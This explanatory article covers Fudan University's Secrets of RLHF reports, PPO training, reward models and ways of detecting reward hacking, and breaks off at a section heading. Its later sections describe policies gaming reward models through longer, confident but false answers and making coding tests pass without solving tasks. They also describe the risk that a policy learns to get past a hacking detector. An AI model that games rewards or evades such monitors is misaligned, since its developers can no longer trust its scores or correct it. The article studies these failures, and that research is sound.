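# Fudan University's Secrets of RLHF reports and the PPO-max training recipe

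## What were the Secrets of RLHF reports, and how does PPO train a chat model?

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* is a pair of technical reports from the natural language processing (NLP) group at Fudan University in Shanghai. They cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a chat model to give the answers that people prefer. The first report, *Part I: PPO*, appeared in July 2023. It examines proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that most chat model developers then used for RLHF, and recommends a combination of settings that the group named PPO-max. The second report, *Part II: Reward Modeling*, from January 2024, covers the reward model, the network that stands in for human judgment during PPO training. The group released code and models alongside the reports under the project name MOSS-RLHF.

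Each report has 27 authors. Rui Zheng, then a doctoral student at Fudan, led the first, which also has co-authors from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The second, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), lists affiliations with two Fudan laboratories and with Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras.

The group explained its motives in an announcement on the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023). OpenAI had used PPO to train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, but had not published the details. Other researchers had little guidance, because most earlier experience with PPO came from games and automation, and trial and error on a large language model is expensive. Zheng added that PPO was the key to stable training, while the quality of the reward model limited how well the trained model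 could perform. The group therefore planned to look for better reward models, and the second report presents that work. The project is called MOSS-RLHF because the group planned to add PPO-max to MOSS, a chat model that Fudan had already open-sourced.

According to its code page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), the team released the training code and four models in July 2023. The models were a Chinese and an English reward model, an English SFT model (a chat model after supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, before any reinforcement learning) and an English model that had gone through the whole process. In January 2024 the team added code for training reward models and a copy of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, annotated with an estimate of how strong each preference is. It also included a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned.

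The team published only the differences between its weights and those of Meta's Llama-7B, which users then add to the original weights. It cited "protocol restrictions", presumably Llama's licence. It also withheld the Chinese SFT model "because of some limitations" that it did not explain. The first report's PPO experiments start from a Chinese SFT model, so anyone who wants to repeat them has to supply their own.

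Zheng, Dou and colleagues presented the first report's analysis in *Delve into PPO*, a paper at a workshop on instruction tuning at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It was one of eight papers given as talks at the workshop, according to NeurIPS's *Oral Presentations* (2023), and the team announced on its code page that it had won the best-paper award there.

### From example dialogues to a reward model

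RLHF, in the form that both reports use, has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a language model that has learned only to continue text and trains it further on dialogues with good answers until it imitates them. The result is the SFT model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, that good demonstrations are expensive to write and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

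The reward model learns from such comparisons. The SFT model writes two responses to a prompt $x$ and a person picks one. Call the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The reward model $r_\psi$ (with adjustable parameters $\psi$) is itself a language model, except that its last layer puts out a single number for the whole response in place of a probability for each possible next word. To connect scores with choices, both reports use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between the two scores:

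$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then adjusts $\psi$ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the formula gives the human choice a probability of 0.88 and the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the chosen response scores 2 points *lower*, the pair adds about 2.13. So the pairs that the model ranks against the human label pull hardest on it, and this includes pairs where the label itself is wrong, a problem that the second report takes up.

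This loss depends only on the differences between scores. As Liu and colleagues note, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Because each comparison concerns a single prompt, the added amount could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. PPO nonetheless averages scores over many prompts and relies on other parts of the training setup to cancel these offsets.

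The first report's version of the loss has a second term, meant to keep the network practised at predicting text. Besides ranking the pair, the network has to give the chosen response a high probability, using an output layer over the vocabulary as an ordinary language model does. Write $p_\psi(y_c \mid x)$ for that probability. With the right sign, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta_{\mathrm{rm}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\psi(y_c \mid x)\big],$$

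where $\beta_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the weight of the language-modelling term. The team set it to 1. Equation 2 of the first report, as printed, has a plus sign in front of this last term, and that is an error. Training lowers the loss, so the printed formula would push the probability of the preferred response *down*, and since the logarithm has no lower limit, this could go on indefinitely and swamp the comparison term. It is almost certainly a slip in the typesetting rather than in the code, because the reward models that came out of the training do roughly track human preferences. But somebody implementing the method from the equation would get a broken reward model. Wang and colleagues print the comparison loss alone in the second report, with the correct sign.

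### Four networks in memory

Reinforcement learning begins once the reward model is ready. PPO needs four networks at the same time:

- the policy, which is the chat model in training and starts as a copy of the SFT model;
- the reference model, a second copy of the SFT model that never changes and serves to measure how far the policy has drifted;
- the reward model, also fixed, which scores finished responses;
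- the critic, which predicts at each point in a response how much reward is still to come, and which trains alongside the policy.

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model. But the reward model gives one score to a complete response, while the critic makes a forecast after every token (a word or a fragment of one), even when the response has barely begun.

All this takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of four 7-billion-parameter networks take up about 56 gigabytes in total, and training the policy and the critic requires more for gradients and optimizer state. The setup also has many places where a mistake could go unnoticed, which is part of why the Fudan group thought PPO deserved its own report.

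### One PPO step

PPO treats writing a response as a series of decisions. At position $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the chat model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token.

Each training step starts with the policy sampling a response to every prompt in a batch. The program stores the probability the policy gave each token it chose, because the update uses these probabilities later.

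The reward model then scores each finished response with a single number, which implementations usually assign as a reward on the last token. Many also subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty at every token. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model.

This leaves a problem of credit. A response of 300 tokens has earned, say, a score of 1, and nothing in that number tells which tokens helped. It may not even be a good score, if most responses to the same prompt get a 2. PPO therefore works with advantages. The advantage of a token is an estimate of how much better it was than the policy's average at that point, and the critic supplies the average. (This is also where prompt-specific offsets in the scores can cancel: the critic sees the prompt, so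 it can learn that scores on it run high.)

The reports use generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Let $r_t$ be the reward at token $t$, let $V_\phi(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction just before the token, and let $T$ be the last position. The first ingredient is the amount by which things turned out better than predicted over a single token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

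with the prediction after the last token set to zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. GAE then adds up the present surprise and all later ones, with weights that shrink:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, decides how far ahead the estimate looks. Take an invented response of three tokens that ends with a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty:

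| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0$ | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Advantage with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The critic's prediction fell after the second token, so with $\lambda = 0$ that token gets a negative advantage and PPO will make it less likely. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the good ending outweighs the dip and PPO will make it more likely. Which update is right depends on how accurate the critic's prediction was. A small $\lambda$ relies more on the critic's predictions and carries over their errors. Setting $\lambda = 1$ uses the final outcome minus the critic's prediction, which removes that bias but adds random variation from every later token to the estimate. In an appendix to the first report, the team compared settings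 and found that, as expected, variance was smaller with $\lambda = 0$ and larger with $\lambda = 1$, but training with $\lambda = 0$ was numerically less stable. The team followed earlier practice and used 0.9 for all other experiments.

Last comes the update. The basic idea is to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower it for the others. Sampling is slow, though, so PPO makes several updates from one batch of responses, and after the first of these the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. The probability ratio keeps track of the change:

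$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the policy at the time of sampling, whose probabilities the program stored. A ratio of 1.3 means that the token has become 30% more likely since then. PPO maximizes the clipped objective

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

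where the clip function cuts the ratio off at $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Because the formula takes the minimum, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in a direction that has already gone far enough, but still allows corrections. Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and its ratio has reached 1.3. The unclipped product is 2.6 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. Raising the probability further doesn't change the objective, so the token no longer contributes to the policy gradient. Now suppose the advantage is −2 at the same ratio, so a bad token has become more likely. The unclipped product is −2.6 and the clipped one is −2.4, so the minimum is −2.6, and lowering the token's probability still improves the objective.

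The team slightly overstates the clip's effect in the first report by describing it as limiting how much the policy can deviate. The clip removes a token's incentive to move further, but all tokens share the same weights, so an update driven by other tokens can still push its ratio out of the band. More importantly, the ratio compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, and the comparison restarts with the next batch, so many small steps can still take the policy far from the SFT model. The KL penalty guards against this drift by measuring the accumulated distance from the SFT model.

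The critic learns from the same batch. The first report's loss for it is the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually followed from position $t$ on. After these updates the policy writes a new batch of responses and the cycle starts again.

Open-source developers largely gave up critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, which replaces the critic with the average score of several responses to the same prompt (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*). Interest in critics has since returned. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better at small batch sizes, while GRPO often matched or overtook it at large ones. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced PPO's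 instability on long chains of reasoning to overly large and noisy policy updates rather than to the critic.

### The set-up of the first report's experiments

Most of the first report consists of ablations, experiments that add, remove or vary one component of PPO at a time and watch what happens to the training. They share one set-up:

| Component | Setting |
|---|---|
| Policy and reference model | Chinese SFT model with 7 billion parameters |
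| Critic and reward model | both start from the trained reward model |
| Training prompts | 20,000 for helpfulness, 8,000 for harmlessness |
| Sampling batch | 128 |
| Training batch | 32 |
| Learning rate, policy | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, critic | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Warm-up | first 10% of steps |
| Each machine | eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, 1 TB of RAM, 128 CPUs |

The team made the SFT model by fine-tuning OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of Llama-7B with extra training on Chinese text. They trained it for two epochs (passes through the data) on a million instruction examples, 400,000 with a single exchange and 600,000 with several. In the PPO runs, one pass through a sampling batch includes four updates, so the probability ratio can move away from 1 before the policy generates new responses. The critic's learning rate is a little over three times the policy's.

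To save time, the team ran these comparisons mainly on a random subset of its Chinese data and stopped each run once it could judge the method. This is reasonable for finding settings that make training collapse, but much less so for finding those that produce the best chat model. The team did no runs at other model sizes, which it lists as a limitation.

The team trained the reward model for its ablations on Chinese comparisons it had commissioned. Professional annotators labelled 39,000 pairs, 31,000 about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness, and the team used 30,000 of these for training. For the English models, it used 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The Chinese reward model matched its annotators' preferences more often than the English one did. The team attributes this to one response being plainly better in most of the Chinese pairs, while the responses in many English pairs were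 close in quality.

Both reward models trained for 1,000 steps, slightly more than one epoch of the data. By step 200, their accuracy on held-out comparisons was already about the same as after a full epoch. But when the team used the 200-step model to start PPO, the results were unsatisfactory. Reward models that agree with human labels equally often can therefore differ in how well PPO works with them.

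## Which measurements show that PPO training is going wrong?

Zheng and colleagues found that neither the reward-model score nor the training losses show whether the chat model is getting better during PPO training. They ran vanilla PPO, without added normalization, clipping or penalties, and kept optimizing. The reward rose and the losses converged smoothly, but when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of the SFT model, higher rewards did not correspond to better responses.

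The losses looked fine because neither one includes any human judgment of the responses. The critic's loss measures how well the critic predicts reward-model scores, and if a policy earns the same inflated score every time, its scores are, if anything, easier to predict. The policy's loss is even less informative. It depends on advantages, which compare each token with the policy's own average, so with an accurate critic they average out to about zero whether the typical response is excellent or terrible.

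Reward hacking means raising the reward-model score without getting better by human judgment. In the Fudan runs, it took the form of what the team calls pattern collapse, where the policy settled into a few fixed response patterns that scored highly.

### How a policy collapses

The team describes the outcome more than the mechanism, but a likely mechanism follows from the way PPO updates a policy.

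Suppose the reward model scores answers a little too highly when they end with a list of general advice. At first the policy ends only a few answers this way. When it does, the score exceeds the critic's prediction, so the list's tokens get positive advantages and PPO makes them more likely. Genuine improvements spread in the same way, but a better fact about a gymnast helps only with questions about that gymnast. A list of advice fits under almost any answer, so updates from many different prompts all make it more likely.

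As lists become more common, the policy writes fewer responses without them. PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples, so an alternative that has stopped appearing cannot regain probability. Once every response has a list, including one no longer earns an above-average reward, but a longer or more emphatic list still might. This moves the policy further and further from the reward model's training data. The team observed that the responses of an over-optimized policy fall outside that distribution, where there is little reason to expect the reward model's scores to track human preferences.

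### Perplexity, length and KL divergence

To find better warning signs, the team compared the training curves of good and bad policies. Perplexity, average response length, and the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model all changed markedly when reward stopped matching human judgment. A program can compute all three without anyone reading a response.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the policy's perplexity is

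$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the policy was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls in a collapse because a policy that writes nearly the same thing every time is rarely uncertain about the next token. But some fall is normal, because PPO shifts probability toward tokens that did well. A policy that has learned to decline harmful requests in standard wording will also have low perplexity on those prompts, which its developers may be happy with. Lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely tokens more often, also reduces perplexity without changing the policy.

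Response length rises in a collapse, because reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores. It can also rise because good answers to some questions need more words, or because the latest batch contains harder questions. A cap on response length can hide this increase, since responses already at the cap can't grow.

The KL divergence rises because the winning patterns were rare in the SFT model's responses. The usual estimate for a sampled response adds up, over its tokens, the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. A little algebra shows how closely this is tied to the other two signals:

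$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = T\,\big(\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \log \mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y)\big).$$

If a hypothetical 100-token response has a perplexity of 2.1 under the reference model and 2.0 under the policy, the estimated KL divergence is about 4.9. If responses later in training have 200 tokens and the policy's perplexity has dropped to 1.5, the estimate rises to about 67, even though perplexity under the reference model is still 2.1. Averaging per token removes the effect of length but not that of perplexity. When KL divergence, response length and perplexity all move together, they are therefore weaker evidence of a problem than three independent measurements would be.

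KL divergence is also hard to interpret because any learning increases it, whether the policy gets better or worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that KL measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of what the change means, and that severe over-optimization happens even under strict KL limits. Anthropic had earlier found that reward-model scores grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Developers might have used this relationship as a baseline for normal training, but the Fudan team found it to be weak in smaller models.

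### The tail of the reward distribution

The full distribution of reward scores is more informative than the average. In an appendix, the team plots reward-model scores at different training steps, using a random subset of a validation set with the same format and source as the training data. The distribution stayed the same while training was stable and developed a long tail after the collapse.

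The team argues that different prompts have different upper limits on the reward that PPO can usefully reach, so the best policy should come from some point before the collapse. This makes the tail useful for choosing among saved checkpoints, but it is a late warning because it appears only after the policy has collapsed. Comparisons also need a fixed set of prompts. Reward-model scores can have a different offset for each prompt, so changing the prompts could alter the distribution even if the policy stayed the same.

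### What was wrong with the reward model

Two of the team's findings about the reward model help to explain why its scores were so easy to inflate.

PPO gave poor results with the reward model's 200-step checkpoint, even though that checkpoint had good accuracy. Accuracy measures only how often the chosen response gets the higher score. PPO also depends on how much higher the score is, and it soon produces responses unlike those in the test pairs. Either of these could explain the difference between the two checkpoints. The critic could also explain it, because it starts from the reward model too, so an undertrained checkpoint may have hurt PPO through both the rewards and the critic. The team gives no figures for this comparison and did not separate the possible causes.

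In the Chinese test pairs on which the reward model and the human label disagreed most, the response with the higher score was notably longer than the one people preferred, and its facts were more or less made up. For a prompt about who Zou Kai is, people preferred a single correct sentence about the Olympic gymnast, born in Sichuan in 1988. The reward model gave a significantly higher score to a longer answer that said he was born in Hunan in 1981 and competed at the Sydney Olympics in 2000.

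In the English pairs, the reward model gave low scores to responses that admitted a lack of information and high scores to confident, misleading ones. One pair answers a request for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The first response asks for more details and doesn't give a recipe, while the second confidently describes kleicha as a kind of porridge. People preferred the first response, but the reward model scored the second higher.

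A policy can write more and sound more confident on nearly any prompt, so PPO is likely to find errors like these. The three signals would pick up the extra length but would not distinguish a long true answer from a long false one.

### How much the signals prove

In the first report, the team chose the signals by comparing runs it already knew to be good or bad. The report doesn't properly test whether the signals can detect a failing run. It gives no threshold for stopping a run and doesn't count how often the signals would have missed a collapse or raised a false alarm.

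Developers can't use an early rise in response length to distinguish stable runs from unstable ones, so false alarms seem likely. In the experiments with different ways of restraining the policy, every variant showed similar changes in length and perplexity early in training, including those that remained stable. The team suspects that a bias in the reward model's preferences caused these changes.

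The Fudan team found it hard to tell which of two similar policies was better, but feasible to notice serious deviations promptly. In its list of limitations, the team says that the reward score cannot reliably predict how well RLHF has worked and that a more suitable indicator still needs to be found.

In the rest of the first report, the team compares PPO settings largely by these curves and counts a setting as stable if it keeps perplexity and KL divergence flat. But a policy that learned nothing would also have flat curves, and a KL penalty directly lowers KL divergence. The curves are therefore good evidence that a setting prevents gross collapse, but only weak evidence that it produces a better chat model.

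### Length as a symptom

In *A Long Way to Go*, published three months after the first report, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of PPO's apparent success came from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, labeled by humans), Stack (answers to technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with artificially generated preferences).

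They sorted responses into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the SFT model's rewards with the PPO model's inside each group. Any gain that remains there can't come from a general shift towards longer responses. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks at nothing but length,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when a response has exactly the target length $L$. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the results with the SFT model's responses.

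| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. On all three datasets, the length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. The judges' preference for long answers could explain part of this, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as ordinary PPO, and won almost as often. The paper's tentative explanation is that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.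 Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The length bias came mainly from the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.72, although always picking the longer response would have matched the human label only 55.7% of the time. The reward model had therefore amplified a slight preference for length in the data. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models trained. The models gave similar scores to both responses in most pairs. The pairs they ranked correctly with high confidence were mostly ones where people had chosen the longer response, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where people had chosen the shorter one. The Fudan team's Chinese examples fit this pattern well.

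Responses should therefore be expected to get longer under ordinary PPO with an ordinary reward model, long before any collapse, and the increase mostly reflects what the reward model rewards. PPO can also succeed without it. When the Stack data was balanced so that longer responses no longer won more often, PPO produced responses averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The same balancing did not work on the other two datasets, and later work such as ODIN changes the reward model to separate length from quality. For monitoring, comparing rewards within groups of equal length seems more useful than watching the average length, because it shows whether anything besides length is improving.

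### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods examine the inside of the models or the content of the responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, October 2025) proposes InfoRM, a reward model with a built-in detector. InfoRM compresses each response into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from this vector alone. Training favors vectors that predict human choices and penalizes them for carrying other information about the response.

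The detector checks whether the policy's responses still look like the SFT model's in this compressed form. It first computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the vectors of SFT responses. For a new response with vector $s$, it then takes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu),$$

which counts a deviation as large if SFT responses vary little in that direction. If the SFT vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a known distribution (chi-squared), so the detector can calculate how often an ordinary response would lie that far out. It flags those with a probability below, say, 1%. The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP.

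Under these assumptions, a healthy policy would have a MOP of about 1%. In practice, Miao and colleagues discard extreme SFT responses to make the normal distribution fit better, so the trend matters more than the exact percentage. In runs with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low early on and then rose sharply. The responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked lay far from the SFT responses, while normal ones stayed close. Miao and colleagues also used MOP to decide when to stop training. With Llama 2 and a standard reward model, stopping early based on MOP produced chat models that GPT-4 judged better than those trained to the end or with a KL penalty.

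MOP goes well beyond the Fudan signals because it comes with a rule for flagging responses and a demonstration that acting on it helps. But a developer has to train an InfoRM model as a monitor even if PPO uses another reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The GPT-4 labels also cover only heavy repetition, refusals of harmless requests, and answers that wander off the question. A fluent invented biography has none of these faults, so the results don't show whether MOP would catch the errors in the Fudan team's examples.

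*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares simple signals with a more elaborate method for detecting reward hacking. The method compares a trained chat model's responses with those of the model before RLHF and learns a reward function that would explain the change. It then breaks this function into interpretable features and finds those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hacked response above a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

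| Kind of hacking | Reward-model score | Simple heuristic | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial set-up with a known true reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Length was a decent detector of length hacking, but the heuristics for the other two kinds did little better than guessing. The reward-model score did somewhat better than one might expect from the Fudan result. The two results are compatible because the detector here ranks individual responses, whereas the Fudan team tested whether a rising average score means a better policy. IR³ needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hacking in question, and it is designed for use after training, when the computing time has already been used.

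*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests whether a monitor can detect reward hacking from a chat model's internal activations while it writes. The tests used three small models fine-tuned with different proportions of reward-hacking examples, and the monitor's estimate of hacking rose with the proportion. On the models trained on hacking data, the monitor's F1 score against GPT-4o's verdicts ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms. These models learned to hack from examples, so it is still unclear how well the monitor would work on a policy that finds its own exploits through PPO.

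*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) builds detection of reward hacking into training. One model searches for exploits in a frozen reward model, while a second, the auditor, learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations. During RLHF, the auditor reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits.

With this approach, the policy may learn to get past the detector. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give this risk in *SimHack* as one reason to predict hacking before training. They study reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where a model can make tests pass without solving the problem. Their simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and estimates when hacking will become dominant under a new training recipe. They used it to choose the order of training tasks and found orders that trained for 96.6% longer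 without hacking. They also found that the initial rate of hacking does not determine when it becomes dominant, and that the onset varies widely between repeated runs. If PPO on human preferences varies similarly between runs, chance could explain part of the difference between a good and a bad run in the Fudan curves.

Developers who can afford it can also have a strong language model read the responses, much as the Fudan team did with GPT-4. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well this works by combining reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets. On its main set of open-ended tasks, off-the-shelf models reached AUROCs between 0.817 and 0.962. The four best were less accurate on MALT and TRACE, two datasets in which models use tools over many turns. Training the detectors further helped unevenly, and the gains did not carry over to other kinds of task.

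## Do normalizing and clipping rewards and advantages help?

A simple way to steady PPO training is to limit the size of rewards and advantages. A reward far above the rest produces large advantages, which push the policy hard towards whatever earned that reward, and in a collapse the highest rewards are the least trustworthy. Zheng and colleagues tested several ways of rescaling or clipping rewards and advantages. Tight limits steadied a run for a while, but the team did not consider any of these methods enough without a further constraint on the policy. Later studies mostly support this for rewards. The evidence for advantages is mixed, as normalizing them made a large difference in some experiments and hardly any in others.

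### Four operations

| Operation | Formula | Source of the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | $r/\sigma_r$ | Record of past rewards |
| Reward normalization and clipping | $\mathrm{clip}\big((r-\mu_r)/\sigma_r,\,-\delta,\,\delta\big)$ | Record of past rewards |
| Advantage normalization and clipping | $\mathrm{clip}\big((\hat A_t-\mu_A)/\sigma_A,\,-\delta,\,\delta\big)$ | Current minibatch |
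| Value-loss clipping | $\max\big((V_\phi-\hat R_t)^2,\,(\bar V-\hat R_t)^2\big)$ | None; uses the critic's earlier prediction |

Here $r$ is the score of a response, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are a mean and standard deviation updated throughout training. For reward scaling, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards. The mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$ cover only the advantages in the current minibatch, which had 32 responses in the Fudan runs.

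An invented example shows what happens to rewards. Suppose past rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and five new responses arrive:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Scaled | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Normalized | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Normalized, clipped at δ = 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Normalized, clipped at δ = 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

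Scaling and normalization preserve the proportions between the gaps, but clipping doesn't. With δ = 0.3, response E gets no more reward than D. This helps if E's higher score comes from a flaw in the reward model, but it discards useful information if E is an excellent answer.

Value-loss clipping acts on the critic. In the usual form, shown in the table, $\bar V$ is the critic's new prediction, clipped to within a set distance of the prediction it made when the policy wrote the response. The loss uses the larger of the clipped and unclipped squared errors. Suppose the old prediction was 0, the return was 2 and the permitted distance is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped error stays at (0.2 − 2)² = 3.24 and is the larger one. Moving the prediction closer to 2 no longer lowers the loss, so the critic learns in small steps.

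### What the Fudan runs showed

Reward scaling by itself did not help. The training curves followed the same pattern with and without it, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that stable training needs tighter constraints. They contrast this with earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, which traced much of PPO's success to small implementation details. However, the caption to the Fudan curves lists scaling among the operations that improve stability. This is hard to reconcile with the text, and any benefit was small at best.

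This is unsurprising because dividing all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which responses are better, and it scales the advantages by the same factor. Adam, the optimizer that most developers use for language models, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Scaling does change the weight of the reward relative to other terms, such as a KL penalty, but vanilla PPO has none.

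Normalizing rewards and clipping them tightly kept training stable for a limited time. If normalized rewards follow a bell curve, about 76% of them lie outside ±0.3, so clipping at δ = 0.3 leaves little more information than whether a response scored above or below average. The curves still drifted upwards at this setting, and the team inferred that pattern collapse would occur in a longer run.

The drift may have continued because the clipping bound moves. The mean $\mu_r$ comes from past rewards, so it rises as the policy scores higher, and the policy can always gain by beating the new average. If the mean adjusts slowly, however, nearly every new response is clipped to +δ, which leaves PPO almost no reward differences to learn from.

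Tight clipping can also erase the difference between good and bad responses to the same prompt. Reward-model scores are higher overall for some prompts than for others, but the normalization uses one mean for all prompts. On a high-scoring prompt, every response may therefore be clipped to +0.3, whether it is good or bad. The critic can learn to subtract a prompt's offset, but it can't recover differences that clipping has removed.

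Runs with different clipping thresholds looked alike early in training. Later, looser clipping let the policy change more and reach higher rewards. The team warns that, as with vanilla PPO, higher rewards don't mean better human ratings. It doesn't report human ratings for each threshold, so the comparison doesn't show which is best.

Severely clipping advantages had effects similar to clipping rewards, but the team considered the advantage threshold more sensitive and harder to choose. In an appendix, the team combined the operations and found that changes to the advantage conflicted with changes to the value function. Two combinations could converge: reward scaling with value clipping, and normalization and clipping of only the rewards and advantages. The team advised against mixing these modifications.

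The report doesn't explain the conflict. One possible explanation is that value clipping keeps the critic from adjusting fast enough when rewards change quickly, so the advantages contain more of the critic's errors. Advantage normalization would then rescale the advantages to a standard size, errors included, and the policy would take full steps on those errors.

### Why act on the reward

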